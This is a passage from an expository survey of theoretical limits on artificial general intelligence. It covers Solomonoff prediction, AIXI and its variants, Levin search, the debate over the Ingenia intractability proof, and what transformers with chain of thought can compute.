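It is much less clear how people would score. Legg and Hutter say that much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and that a person might not score far above some learning algorithms. If people may do only moderately well on the measure, it specifies AGI indirectly at best. AIXI would presumably learn human tasks if it had enough experience of them, but a high score for a lesser agent does not show that it could write a contract or look after a patient.

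The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter defend the principle with an intelligence-test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits all four numbers and gives 58, yet everyone accepts 10. This shows that people share the preference, but not that it leads to better predictions. Some preference is unavoidable, though, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that all learners perform equally well on average when all possible patterns count equally.

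### Why no program can compute these ideals

Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could compute K for every string. With perhaps a thousand more bits, we could make it go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. An 11,000-bit program would then print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K for every string.

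M is slightly more tractable. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding the weight of each one whose output begins with *x*. The total approaches M(*x*) from below, but nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print *x*.

A better definition would not avoid the problem, because Gold's limit on learning algorithms has a counterpart for predictors. Given any computable predictor of binary digits, a program can run the predictor and always print the opposite of the digit to which it assigns a higher probability. The program's output is a computable sequence, and the predictor gets every digit of it wrong.

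AIXI has the same problem and also requires computation for planning. With ten possible actions and ten possible percepts at each step, planning only 20 steps ahead requires considering 100^20 = 10^40 sequences of events.

### Levin search, AIXItl and the Gödel machine

Researchers have therefore looked for computable procedures that keep some of the guarantees. In 1973 Leonid Levin described one for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives each program *p* a share 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) of the computing time, and stops when one of them produces an answer that passes the check. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version for an ordinary computer. In each round, it runs every program *p* of up to log₂ *t* bits for at most *t* · 2^(−ℓ(*p*)) steps, where *t* is the round's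 budget, then doubles *t* and starts again.

If some program *p* solves the problem in *t*(*p*) steps, Levin search solves it in about 2^ℓ(*p*) · *t*(*p*) steps. The factor 2^ℓ(*p*) stays the same as the problem gets larger, so complexity theorists treat it as a constant and call Levin search optimal. The table shows how long Levin search would take if *p* needs a million steps and the computer performs a billion billion steps a second.

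| Length of the right program | Time for Levin search |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | about a microsecond |
| 50 bits | about 19 minutes |
| 100 bits | about 40 billion years |
| 1,000 bits | about 10^281 years |

A thousand bits is 125 characters of text. Levin himself says in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) that this concept of optimality completely ignores constant factors. He infers that people must have efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms built in.

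Hutter found a way to shrink the factor. The algorithm in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2001) searches for a program together with a proof that the program solves the problem within a certain time. It is eventually only five times slower than the fastest program with such a proof. But it also adds a fixed start-up time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof. On any problem that people could actually finish, this added time is as prohibitive as the exponential factor was.

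AIXItl, which Hutter presents in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, applies the same idea to agents. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl keeps only programs proven never to overestimate their reward, and takes the action from whichever of these has the highest estimate. It therefore performs at least as well as any agent within these limits whose estimates can be proven not to be too high. However, each action takes on the order of *t* · 2^*l* steps, and 2^*l* is about 10^2408 when *l* is one kilobyte.

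The Gödel machine modifies its own code instead of working through a list of rival programs. It starts with ordinary software for its task, axioms that describe its hardware, code and goal, and a program that searches for proofs. In *Gödel Machines* (first version 2003), Schmidhuber designed it to rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, as soon as it proves that the rewrite will be useful. Each rewrite is globally optimal in the sense that the machine has also proved that switching now is better than continuing to search for a better rewrite.

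Requiring proof that a rewrite will help protects Schmidhuber's Gödel machine from bad rewrites but leaves it almost unable to change itself. Engineers seldom have such a proof, so they try a change and measure the result. Schmidhuber's guarantee applies only where the benefit of a rewrite is provable, and finding the proof can take exponentially long. Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the machine also cannot prove in general that a successor relying on the same axioms will prove only true statements.

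### The choice of machine

All these definitions refer to some universal machine, but the theory doesn't specify which one. The choice matters relatively little for prediction because, by the translator argument, changing machines adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) accepts that different Solomonoff priors converge as the data grow, but points out that no scientist or AI system could use any of them, because they are uncomputable. A computable substitute loses the general guarantee because it fails on the opposite-digit sequence.

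*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the choice of universal machine can be disastrous for AIXI. Its main example is a "dogmatic" prior. For any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing, there is a universal machine on which a very short program describes a world that looks normal as long as the agent behaves that way, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI starts with a high probability of being in that world. As long as it conforms and expects a reward above some small threshold, it has no reason to risk trying anything else, so it never observes evidence against the dogma.

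A predictor avoids this problem because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions. In one of Leike and Hutter's cases, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly but follows a dogma that gets only a third of them right, so random guessing does better. They also show that for any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, there is a choice of machine under which that behaviour has close to the highest possible universal intelligence. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

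Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine, which weakens the reply that such machines are perverse and that we should use a natural one instead. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine is standard. The problem can also arise when the translators are short. With a threshold of one thousandth of the maximum reward, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with ten extra bits each.

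Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs would justify. An agent called BayesExp does this, and in the long run its average performance approaches the best possible from the situation it has reached, whichever machine defines its prior. But it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and some of them may lead to traps that it can never leave. People avoid much of this harm because they start with some knowledge of which experiments are dangerous. In AIXI, such knowledge would have to come from the choice of machine, so the theory does not specify an important part of the agent.

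### An agent outside its world

AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. AIXI can learn that a certain action is followed by zero reward, but it cannot represent the possibility that the action would damage its own ability to choose. This is because AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments contains AIXI or another agent like it.

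The obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter tested this idea on an environment that returns the agent's last action as its reward, and proved that for some sequences of actions Solomonoff's predictor never fully learns even this rule. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities so that they add up to 1, a standard step, solves the problem for all deterministic environments. It is not known whether the agent would ever choose the actions that cause this failure.

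A more developed fix uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of any program in a class, including programs that consult the oracle. In a case like Contrary, the program that does the opposite of whatever Checker answers, the oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random. An agent with such an oracle can include itself and equally powerful agents among its hypotheses. A trial-and-error machine can approximate the oracle. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a better computability result than any known for AIXI.

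*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses these oracles to build agents that predict both the world and themselves, and proves that such agents can predict one another consistently. Suppose two identical agents must each decide whether to cooperate, and each would gain by defecting whatever the other did. Classical game theory recommends defection, but embedded agents can cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

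So the objection has an answer, and the definition of an ideal agent has improved since 2000. But the reflective version still assumes unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call a serious limitation.

### Prediction, compression and language models

Levin search takes longer when the right program is longer, and the program's length depends on the code in which it is written. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2026) points out that experience can improve the code. A learner can give a short name to a piece of program that keeps turning up in successful solutions, which shortens every program that uses it. The freedom to choose the machine is a problem for the theory, but a learner can use it to speed up its search. Cutting the right program from 100 bits to 60 would reduce the 40 billion years in the table above to 13 days.

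Learning a good code is the same task as learning to predict. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor that uses about −log₂ *P* bits for a symbol that the predictor assigned probability *P*. A symbol with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014. The total number of bits is the loss that engineers minimise when training a language model to predict the next piece of text. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) formalises the equivalence but notes that predictors built from ordinary compression programs work poorly compared with language models.

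In the other direction, Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compressed image data to 48.0% of its original size, against 61.7% for the image format PNG, and audio to 21.0%, against 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. The team had not trained it for either task. These figures leave out the size of the model, which is far larger than the gigabyte of data in the test. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) counts model size and finds that small models, with up to 20 million parameters, can still compete with standard compressors, but only on types of data they were trained on.

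A network trained on sequences from many sources achieves the lowest possible loss by weighting each source by its frequency in training and updating the weights as it processes a sequence. If the sources are random programs on a universal machine, this ideal is Solomonoff's predictor. Genewein and colleagues regard training on varied human text as a rough approximation to it, with a strong but useful bias towards what people write about.

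*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) replies that good compression is compatible with Solomonoff induction but does not show that a model is performing it, because any good statistical predictor compresses well. That is correct, and models' behaviour outside their training range is a reason to doubt that they perform it. In one experiment that Genewein and colleagues describe, transformers matched an exact Bayesian predictor on sequences of 256 steps, the length they had trained on, but failed badly at 1,024 steps, where the exact predictor still worked well.

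Even a nearly perfect approximation loses the universal guarantee, because it can do very well on average and still fail completely in a rare environment. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose training loss is η bits above the ideal. Its extra error is only of order η when averaged over environments with Solomonoff's weights, but it can be of order η · 2^K in a single environment of complexity K. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 30, η · 2^K is about a million bits.

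In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested how far universal prediction can get without any human data. They started two small transformers from random weights. The generator wrote programs for a minimal universal machine, and the learner practised predicting the bytes that the programs printed. The generator earned a reward for programs that pushed the learner further in the direction of its recent learning. The learner had fewer than 25 million parameters and read up to 34.36 billion single-byte tokens. They then measured how well it predicted real text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. The learner had never trained on natural data, although they had used its results on text and DNA to choose training settings.

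Its predictions improved steadily with computing power on all of these. It could also learn new tasks, such as reversing a string, from examples with almost 100% accuracy. For comparison, the experimenters trained models on programs drawn at random with a fixed preference for short ones, as in Solomonoff's prior. These models improved much more slowly and showed little ability to learn from examples. In 164 million random programs, the experimenters found sequences like 1, 3, 5, 7 but no Fibonacci numbers, powers or quadratics. The generator had produced all of these by round 512, while random sampling would need more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce any one of them.

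This is good evidence that some of what a model learns from human text is general structure it could learn elsewhere. It also shows that Solomonoff's prior gives little practical help on its own, since both methods had access to every computable sequence and differed only in how they searched. Better search is still limited because, as Cowsik and colleagues point out, no amount of self-play can supply facts about a particular world, which a learner has to get from that world.

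## Whether general intelligence can be learned in feasible time

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI, but a program that falls short of the ideal may still be as good as a person, as in chess. How much time and memory it would take to find and run such a program is a question for computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much of each a problem requires.

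### The size of the lookup table

In principle, a program could converse like a person by looking up its replies in a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. The only problem is the table's size. Suppose two people type 12,000 characters between them in an hour, using 26 letters and a space. There are 27^12,000, or about 10^17,200, possible conversations of that length. Even a table for 56-character exchanges would have more entries than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

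Excluding gibberish doesn't help much. If each character of English carries about one bit of information, as Shannon roughly estimated in 1951, there are still about 2^12,000, or 10^3,600, sensible conversations.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) allows for a conversation of 10^20 bits, far more than anyone exchanges before deciding that someone else is conscious. The number of entries in a lookup table covering every such conversation would have about 30 billion billion digits. Because that number is finite, Aaronson concludes that any fundamental barrier to computers passing the Turing test would lie outside computability theory.

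Penrose considered a similar case, a computer that contains nothing but a list of mathematical statements, and objected that it could be right only by chance. Aaronson thinks Penrose should have objected to the resources such a computer would need. The claim would then be that any program that passes the test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Unlike the claim that no program can pass the test, this one is not trivially false. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for it, and sees little hope of a proof either way while much simpler conjectures remain unproved.

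The computing resources a program needs also affect what we can infer from a good conversation with it. The table can hold one without thinking, because somebody has already written down every reply. A program small enough to run has to work out most of its replies, and several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that it could do this only if it had concepts and could learn and reason.

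### Tractable problems and tractable minds

A problem is tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time. For a problem of size 100, a program that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps. A program that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30, which would take 40,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second. Polynomial time is only a rough guide to which programs are fast in practice. Aaronson points out that a program taking 1.00000001^*n* steps, though exponential, would be much faster than one taking *n*^10,000 steps at any size people care about.

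Solutions to many problems, such as large sudokus, are easy to check but apparently hard to find. In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and P is the class of problems that can be solved quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Almost all experts believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

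In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel considered what would follow if a machine could find any proof of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps. He wrote that such a machine could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, even though the decision problem is unsolvable.

As far as anyone can tell, however, NP-hard problems are at least as hard for people as for computers, and people are certainly no better at factoring large numbers. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij made this a principle in her tractable cognition thesis (2008), which holds that human mental capacities must be tractable. A theory of how people reason or plan therefore needs revising if it would require them to solve an intractable problem.

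If the thesis is true, an intelligent program may need little computation to run. Finding that program could still take an infeasible amount, a possibility that Aaronson credits to the mathematician Gil Kalai.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that using machine learning to find a program that behaves like a person is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who trains an AI on examples of human behaviour. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. In this scenario, such a program is guaranteed to exist, and it may be fast.

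They call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person did in it. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, for which

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of bits that describe a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* is the set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The method has to produce such a program only with probability δ(*n*). Both ε(*n*) and δ(*n*) can be small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/*n^d* for some fixed *d*.

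This standard is extremely low. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With *n* = 100 and ε(*n*) = 1/*n*², a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time meets the standard.

The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with people. A source produces pairs, each made up of an *n*-bit string and a single bit, and there is a limit *k* on program length. The source is guaranteed to be one of two kinds:

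- **Perfect:** some fast program of at most *k* bits always predicts the single bit correctly from the string.
- **Chance:** no program of at most *k* bits, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(*n^c*), where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *n* = 1,000 and *c* = 1/2, the most that any program can gain over guessing is about one in three billion.

The problem is to tell which kind it is. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning could be used to solve it quickly.

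1. Suppose that some method, call it Learner, solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat its strings as situations and its single bits as behaviours, and set K = *k*. Random guessing is now right half the time.
3. Run Learner many times, and test every program it produces on fresh examples. Each run may have only a small chance of success, but repetition makes up for that. If the chance is 1%, a thousand runs will all fail less than once in 20,000 attempts.
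4. If the source is Perfect, a suitable program exists, so at least one run almost certainly produces a program that does noticeably better than guessing.
5. If the source is Chance, no program of the permitted length does noticeably better than guessing, so none of Learner's programs will.
6. The best test score therefore reveals the kind of source in polynomial time. By Hirahara's result this is impossible (assuming, as most experts do, that NP-hard problems have no fast methods even with random choices). So Learner cannot exist.

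Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like until somebody tests it rigorously. They expect such systems to be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however much they improve. They conclude the same about single capacities such as language and perception, which they consider as open-ended as the whole mind. They argue that building the mind in parts would not help, because either making the parts or joining them would still be intractable. They still accept that cognition is a form of computation, and want researchers to use the theory of computation to understand minds instead of trying to build them.

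### What the theorem is about

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 2, which requires Learner to handle whatever source the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on that source, which would make the proof invalid. The theorem holds if D can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, but it then shows only that no method learns everything, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. Nobody has shown that the problem is hard when D is the distribution of human behaviour.

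No step of the proof changes if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The same reasoning would therefore make it intractable to learn to classify those photographs, yet neural networks have done this successfully since 2012. It would even apply to learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above the midpoint of the scale.

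A cipher gives a clear example of a hard distribution. Suppose each situation is a random string, and the correct behaviour is the first bit of that string after encryption with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can write a short, fast program that is always right. Without the key, if the cipher is secure, no feasible amount of study lets a learner do noticeably better than guessing. Human behaviour is nothing like this, since people's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

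Guerzhoy writes that van Rooij and colleagues consider it important that their proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. But the cipher also meets that condition, so the condition does not exclude distributions unrelated to people.

A better defence is that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, including encryption, so human behaviour contains the hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that the written steps would then be part of the data and might make learning much easier. Leaving out both the steps and the key creates an unnatural problem. Predicting encrypted output without the key would also be a strange standard for AGI, since other people cannot do it either, and a machine that encrypts correctly when given the key already matches what they can do.

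Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of that type are NP-hard in general. In the satisfiability problem, or SAT, we have to satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" all at once. SAT is NP-hard, but it is tractable if each condition has only two parts. This is because "A or B" means that if A is false then B must be true, and a program can follow these implications until it either reaches a contradiction or has ruled one out.

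In complexity theory, a single case cannot be intractable. Any one SAT problem has a yes-or-no answer, so a program that just prints that answer solves it instantly. Similarly, if a program for human behaviour exists, some "learning method" prints that program without looking at any data. This method is useless to anyone who doesn't already know the program, but it meets the definition of a fast method. To prove that human behaviour is unlearnable, one would therefore have to define a family of problems and show that engineers need a method for all of them.

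Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty, because Ingenia's conditions are better than any engineer's. Most of the conditions are better, but requiring success on every distribution makes the task harder, so the result is not a lower bound on the difficulty of anything engineers have to do.

Their claim that current AIs fail even the theorem's low standard also conflicts with experience. A language model typically chooses the next piece of text from tens of thousands of candidates, and it picks the one a person wrote far more often than random guessing would. This is a long way from human-level intelligence, but far above the 1.01% in the earlier example.

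Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved the opposite. The distribution of human behaviour may still be too hard to learn, and he agrees that AGI has not been proved inevitable. Van Rooij and Guest repeat the original conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they predict that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. The main text of that article cites the 2024 proof as settled and does not discuss which distributions the proof covers.

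### No free lunch, and inductive bias

The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learners do equally well on average over all possible problems, which may also seem to be a problem for any general learner. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) credits the theorems to the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert.

For example, suppose a learner has seen the correct label, 0 or 1, for five of the eight three-bit strings. The other three can have any of 2³ = 8 combinations of labels. Whatever the learner predicts for one of the unseen strings, it will be right in four of the combinations and wrong in the other four. So, averaged over all eight combinations, a learner that extends the pattern it has seen does no better on the unseen strings than one that always predicts the opposite.

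This limits people as much as machines. It matters little for AGI because the problems people face are not a random sample of all possible problems. A learner can do well on them if it has a suitable *inductive bias*, meaning a tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data.

A good bias can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner chooses from N possible rules, one of which is always right. A rule that is wrong more than 1% of the time has at most a 0.99^*m* chance of fitting *m* random examples. The chance that at least one such rule fits them all is therefore at most N · 0.99^*m*, which falls below 1% after about 100 · (ln N + 4.6) examples.

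| Rules the learner considers, for cases described by 20 yes-or-no features | Number of rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible rule | 2^1,048,576 | about 73 million |
| Rules that require some features to be present and others to be absent | 3^20, or 3.5 billion | about 2,700 |

There are only 1,048,576 cases, so without a bias the learner might as well memorise them all. The bias lets it learn from a tiny fraction of them, provided the right rule is of the simple kind.

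The simple rules are also quick to find. The learner starts with every feature both required and forbidden, and drops any requirement that a positive example violates. For programs in general, the search is the difficult part. By the same formula, if a perfect program of at most a million bits exists, about 70 million examples are enough to identify a program that is at least 99% accurate. But the obvious way to find such a program is to try up to 2^1,000,000 candidates. Van Rooij and colleagues list both time and samples among the resources that would become astronomical, but for a Perfect source only the time has to be astronomical.

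The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias suited to photographs. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, which assumes that an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it is. A detector covering a 5-by-5-pixel patch needs 25 adjustable numbers, whereas one connected separately to every pixel of a million-pixel picture needs a million. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find equally good biases for AGI, but knows of no proof that finding them is impossible.

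### Children and evolution

Many objections to language models are about learning, even when they seem to be about something more basic. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) gives the example of the objection that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough neural network could represent one, so the objection is a claim that training on text will not produce it.

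Children are the best evidence that general intelligence can be learned in feasible time, as well as a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues accept, a child's brain runs a method that learns human behaviour within a few years. But children can act on the world and ask questions, which Ingenia cannot do, and they start with biases that evolution took a very long time to produce. Engineers could still be unable to find those biases in feasible time.

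Gödel doubted that evolution had enough time to produce humans, and in a 1972 letter he predicted a mathematical theorem showing that the laws of physics were overwhelmingly unlikely to form a human body within geological time from a random starting point. Aaronson sees no reason to prefer this intuition to the consensus of biologists. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant has begun a theory of what can evolve in a polynomial number of generations, but Aaronson says we are nowhere near being able to use it to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for the human brain to evolve.

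Guerzhoy argues that anyone who thinks a physical process cannot tractably produce human-level language has to explain how such language arose on Earth. He offers two explanations, that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event took place, and finds the first easier to believe. But his point about SAT suggests a third, that the general problem is hard and evolution faced an easy case of it.

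Evolution produced general intelligence only once, so its success doesn't show how the resources needed grow with the size of the problem. It does suggest an upper limit of four billion years of life on one planet for this one case. Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can learn from the recorded behaviour of creatures that are already intelligent. Even the upper limit could be misleading if Earth was extraordinarily lucky, since observers would exist only on planets where evolution succeeded.

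## What transformers and agents can compute

In practice, engineers look for intelligent programs by training neural networks, and training can only find functions that the network's design can represent. Researchers call the set of those functions the design's expressivity. Today's large language models are built on the transformer, and how much a transformer can compute depends on how much text it may write before it answers and what kind of memory it has.

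### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known result on expressivity is the universal approximation theorem, which the mathematician George Cybenko and others proved in 1989. Take any continuous function *f* with a fixed number of inputs, any closed and bounded region of those inputs, and any tolerance ε above zero. Then there is a network *g*, with a single layer of units between input and output, for which

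|*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| < ε for every *x* in the region

For example, let *f*(*x*) = *x*² for *x* between 0 and 1. A common type of unit outputs max(0, *x* − *c*), which is zero up to *c* and then rises in a straight line. Ten such units with suitable weights add up to ten straight segments that meet the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and stay within 0.0025 of it. More units give a closer fit.

The theorem guarantees nothing outside the region. At *x* = 10, this network gives 18.1 instead of 100. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of units needed, which for some functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Most importantly, it doesn't show that training will find the right weights. The lookup table of all conversations has a similar problem, since it exists in theory but nobody could fill it in.

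The theorem also assumes a fixed number of inputs, while a text can have any length. For language models, the more useful question is what one design can do as its input gets longer.

### One pass through a transformer

A transformer turns each input token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds a weighted average of information from other tokens to each token's list, and a small network then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the final token's list determines which token comes next. A longer input increases the amount of computation in each layer but not the number of layers.

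*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results comparing this process with circuits made of logic gates. Two classes of problems matter most.

- **TC0** contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows polynomially. The gates are NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Roughly, these are the problems that a very large team could finish in a fixed number of rounds.
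- **P** contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. The steps may all depend on one another, and their number may grow with the input.

Everything in TC0 is also in P. Most experts believe that P is larger, but nobody has proved it, so the claims below that some task is beyond TC0 depend on unproved conjectures like this one.

Deciding a majority vote is in TC0 because one MAJORITY gate can do it, but tracking the cups in a shell game probably isn't. Suppose five cups are in a row, and the task is to find their final order after a list of moves, each of which rearranges them. The obvious method applies the moves one at a time. It is faster to combine the moves in pairs, in parallel, and then combine the results in pairs until one is left, but this still takes 10 rounds for 1,024 moves and 20 for about a million. As the list grows, a transformer with a fixed number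 of layers eventually has too few to carry out all the rounds of this method.

Theorists prove that a transformer answering in one pass stays within TC0 by replacing each of its operations with a small circuit. Attention is the hardest operation to replace, because it averages *n* numbers for an input of *n* tokens. If the length of each number in bits is proportional to log *n*, a circuit with MAJORITY gates can compute the average in a fixed number of layers. The transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so the whole circuit does too.

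Precision has to grow like this because telling more positions apart takes more bits. A million positions take 20. With a fixed number of bits, the transformer falls into a smaller class that lacks MAJORITY gates and cannot count votes at every input length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that precision and the number of layers are the main factors. If the input includes enough filler tokens for extra parallel work, the type of attention and the length of the lists make no difference.

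### What chain of thought adds

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and rereads before answering. The model runs one pass for each token, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes, so the number of successive steps is no longer fixed. The following summary, for an input of *n* tokens, comes from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can compute |
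|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | Shell games and similar tasks, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² steps |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The second row holds because a short chain has few possible contents. A chain of 20 binary digits, for example, has only about a million. A circuit can check all of them at once, testing whether the transformer would have written each digit after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit uses its answer. If the chain's length is proportional to log *n*, the number of candidates is only polynomial in *n*, so the circuit stays within TC0.

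*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved the result for P, using a slightly modified transformer and an idealised form of attention that averages only the tokens with the highest score. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) later proved the result in the last row for softmax attention, the kind that real models use. "Turing-complete" means able to compute everything that Turing machines can. Long computations still need a lot of computing power. A chain of *n*² tokens for a 10,000-token input has 100 million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is likely to be intractable in practice.

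Some designs can also add steps without writing text, by running the same layers repeatedly and feeding the resulting lists of numbers back in without turning them into tokens. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, show that this suits parallel work. For example, a chain of thought can add 1,024 numbers by writing out 1,023 additions one by one, while repeated layers need only 10 repetitions if each one adds the remaining numbers in pairs. Chain of thought has an advantage in approximate counting, because choosing tokens at random lets a model estimate quantities by sampling.

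### How written tokens can replace a tape

A transformer has no tape, so the proofs have to show that a chain of thought can do the same job. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brosamle and Eckstein, 2026) traces the basic method to a 2021 paper by Pérez and colleagues. For each step of the Turing machine, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved.

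A machine can change the sign of a binary number the way computers usually do, by flipping every digit and then adding one. It starts on square 1 of a tape that reads 010, which stands for 2. In the state "flip", it moves right and flips each digit until it reaches a blank. It then switches to the state "add" and moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0, which it changes to 1 before stopping.

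| Token | Square | Symbol read | Where the transformer finds it | What the token records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | input | flip, wrote 1, right |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | input | flip, wrote 0, right |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | input | flip, wrote 1, right |
| 4 | 4 | blank | input | add, wrote blank, left |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | token 3 | add, wrote 0, left |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | token 2 | stop, wrote 1 |

The tape now reads 110, which stands for −2. No token contains the tape or the position of the head, so the transformer recomputes both for each token. For token 5, it does so in three steps.

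1. It adds up the moves so far. Three moves right and one left put the head two squares to the right of square 1, on square 3.
2. It finds the last time the head was on square 3, which was at token 3.
3. It reads what the machine wrote then. That was 1, although the original input had 0 there.

The first two steps are awkward because attention produces averages, not sums. If the head is *x* squares from the start after *i* moves, the transformer gets *x*/*i*, which it cannot compare directly with a value from another time. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by rescaling the pair (*x*/*i*, 1/*i*) to a standard length. The *i* cancels out, so two results match if and only if the head was on the same square both times.

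### Why fixed precision falls short

Real models do their arithmetic with a fixed number of bits. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single transformer with fixed precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, however long its chain of thought.

1. The transformer encodes the distance between two tokens with sines and cosines. After rounding, these values repeat exactly every *C* positions, for some number *C*.
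2. In a long enough sum, so many tokens look identical to the transformer that *C* more of them make no difference. Either each one's weight rounds to zero, or the total of the weights exceeds the largest number available, and Qiao and colleagues' rounding rules then set every weight to zero.
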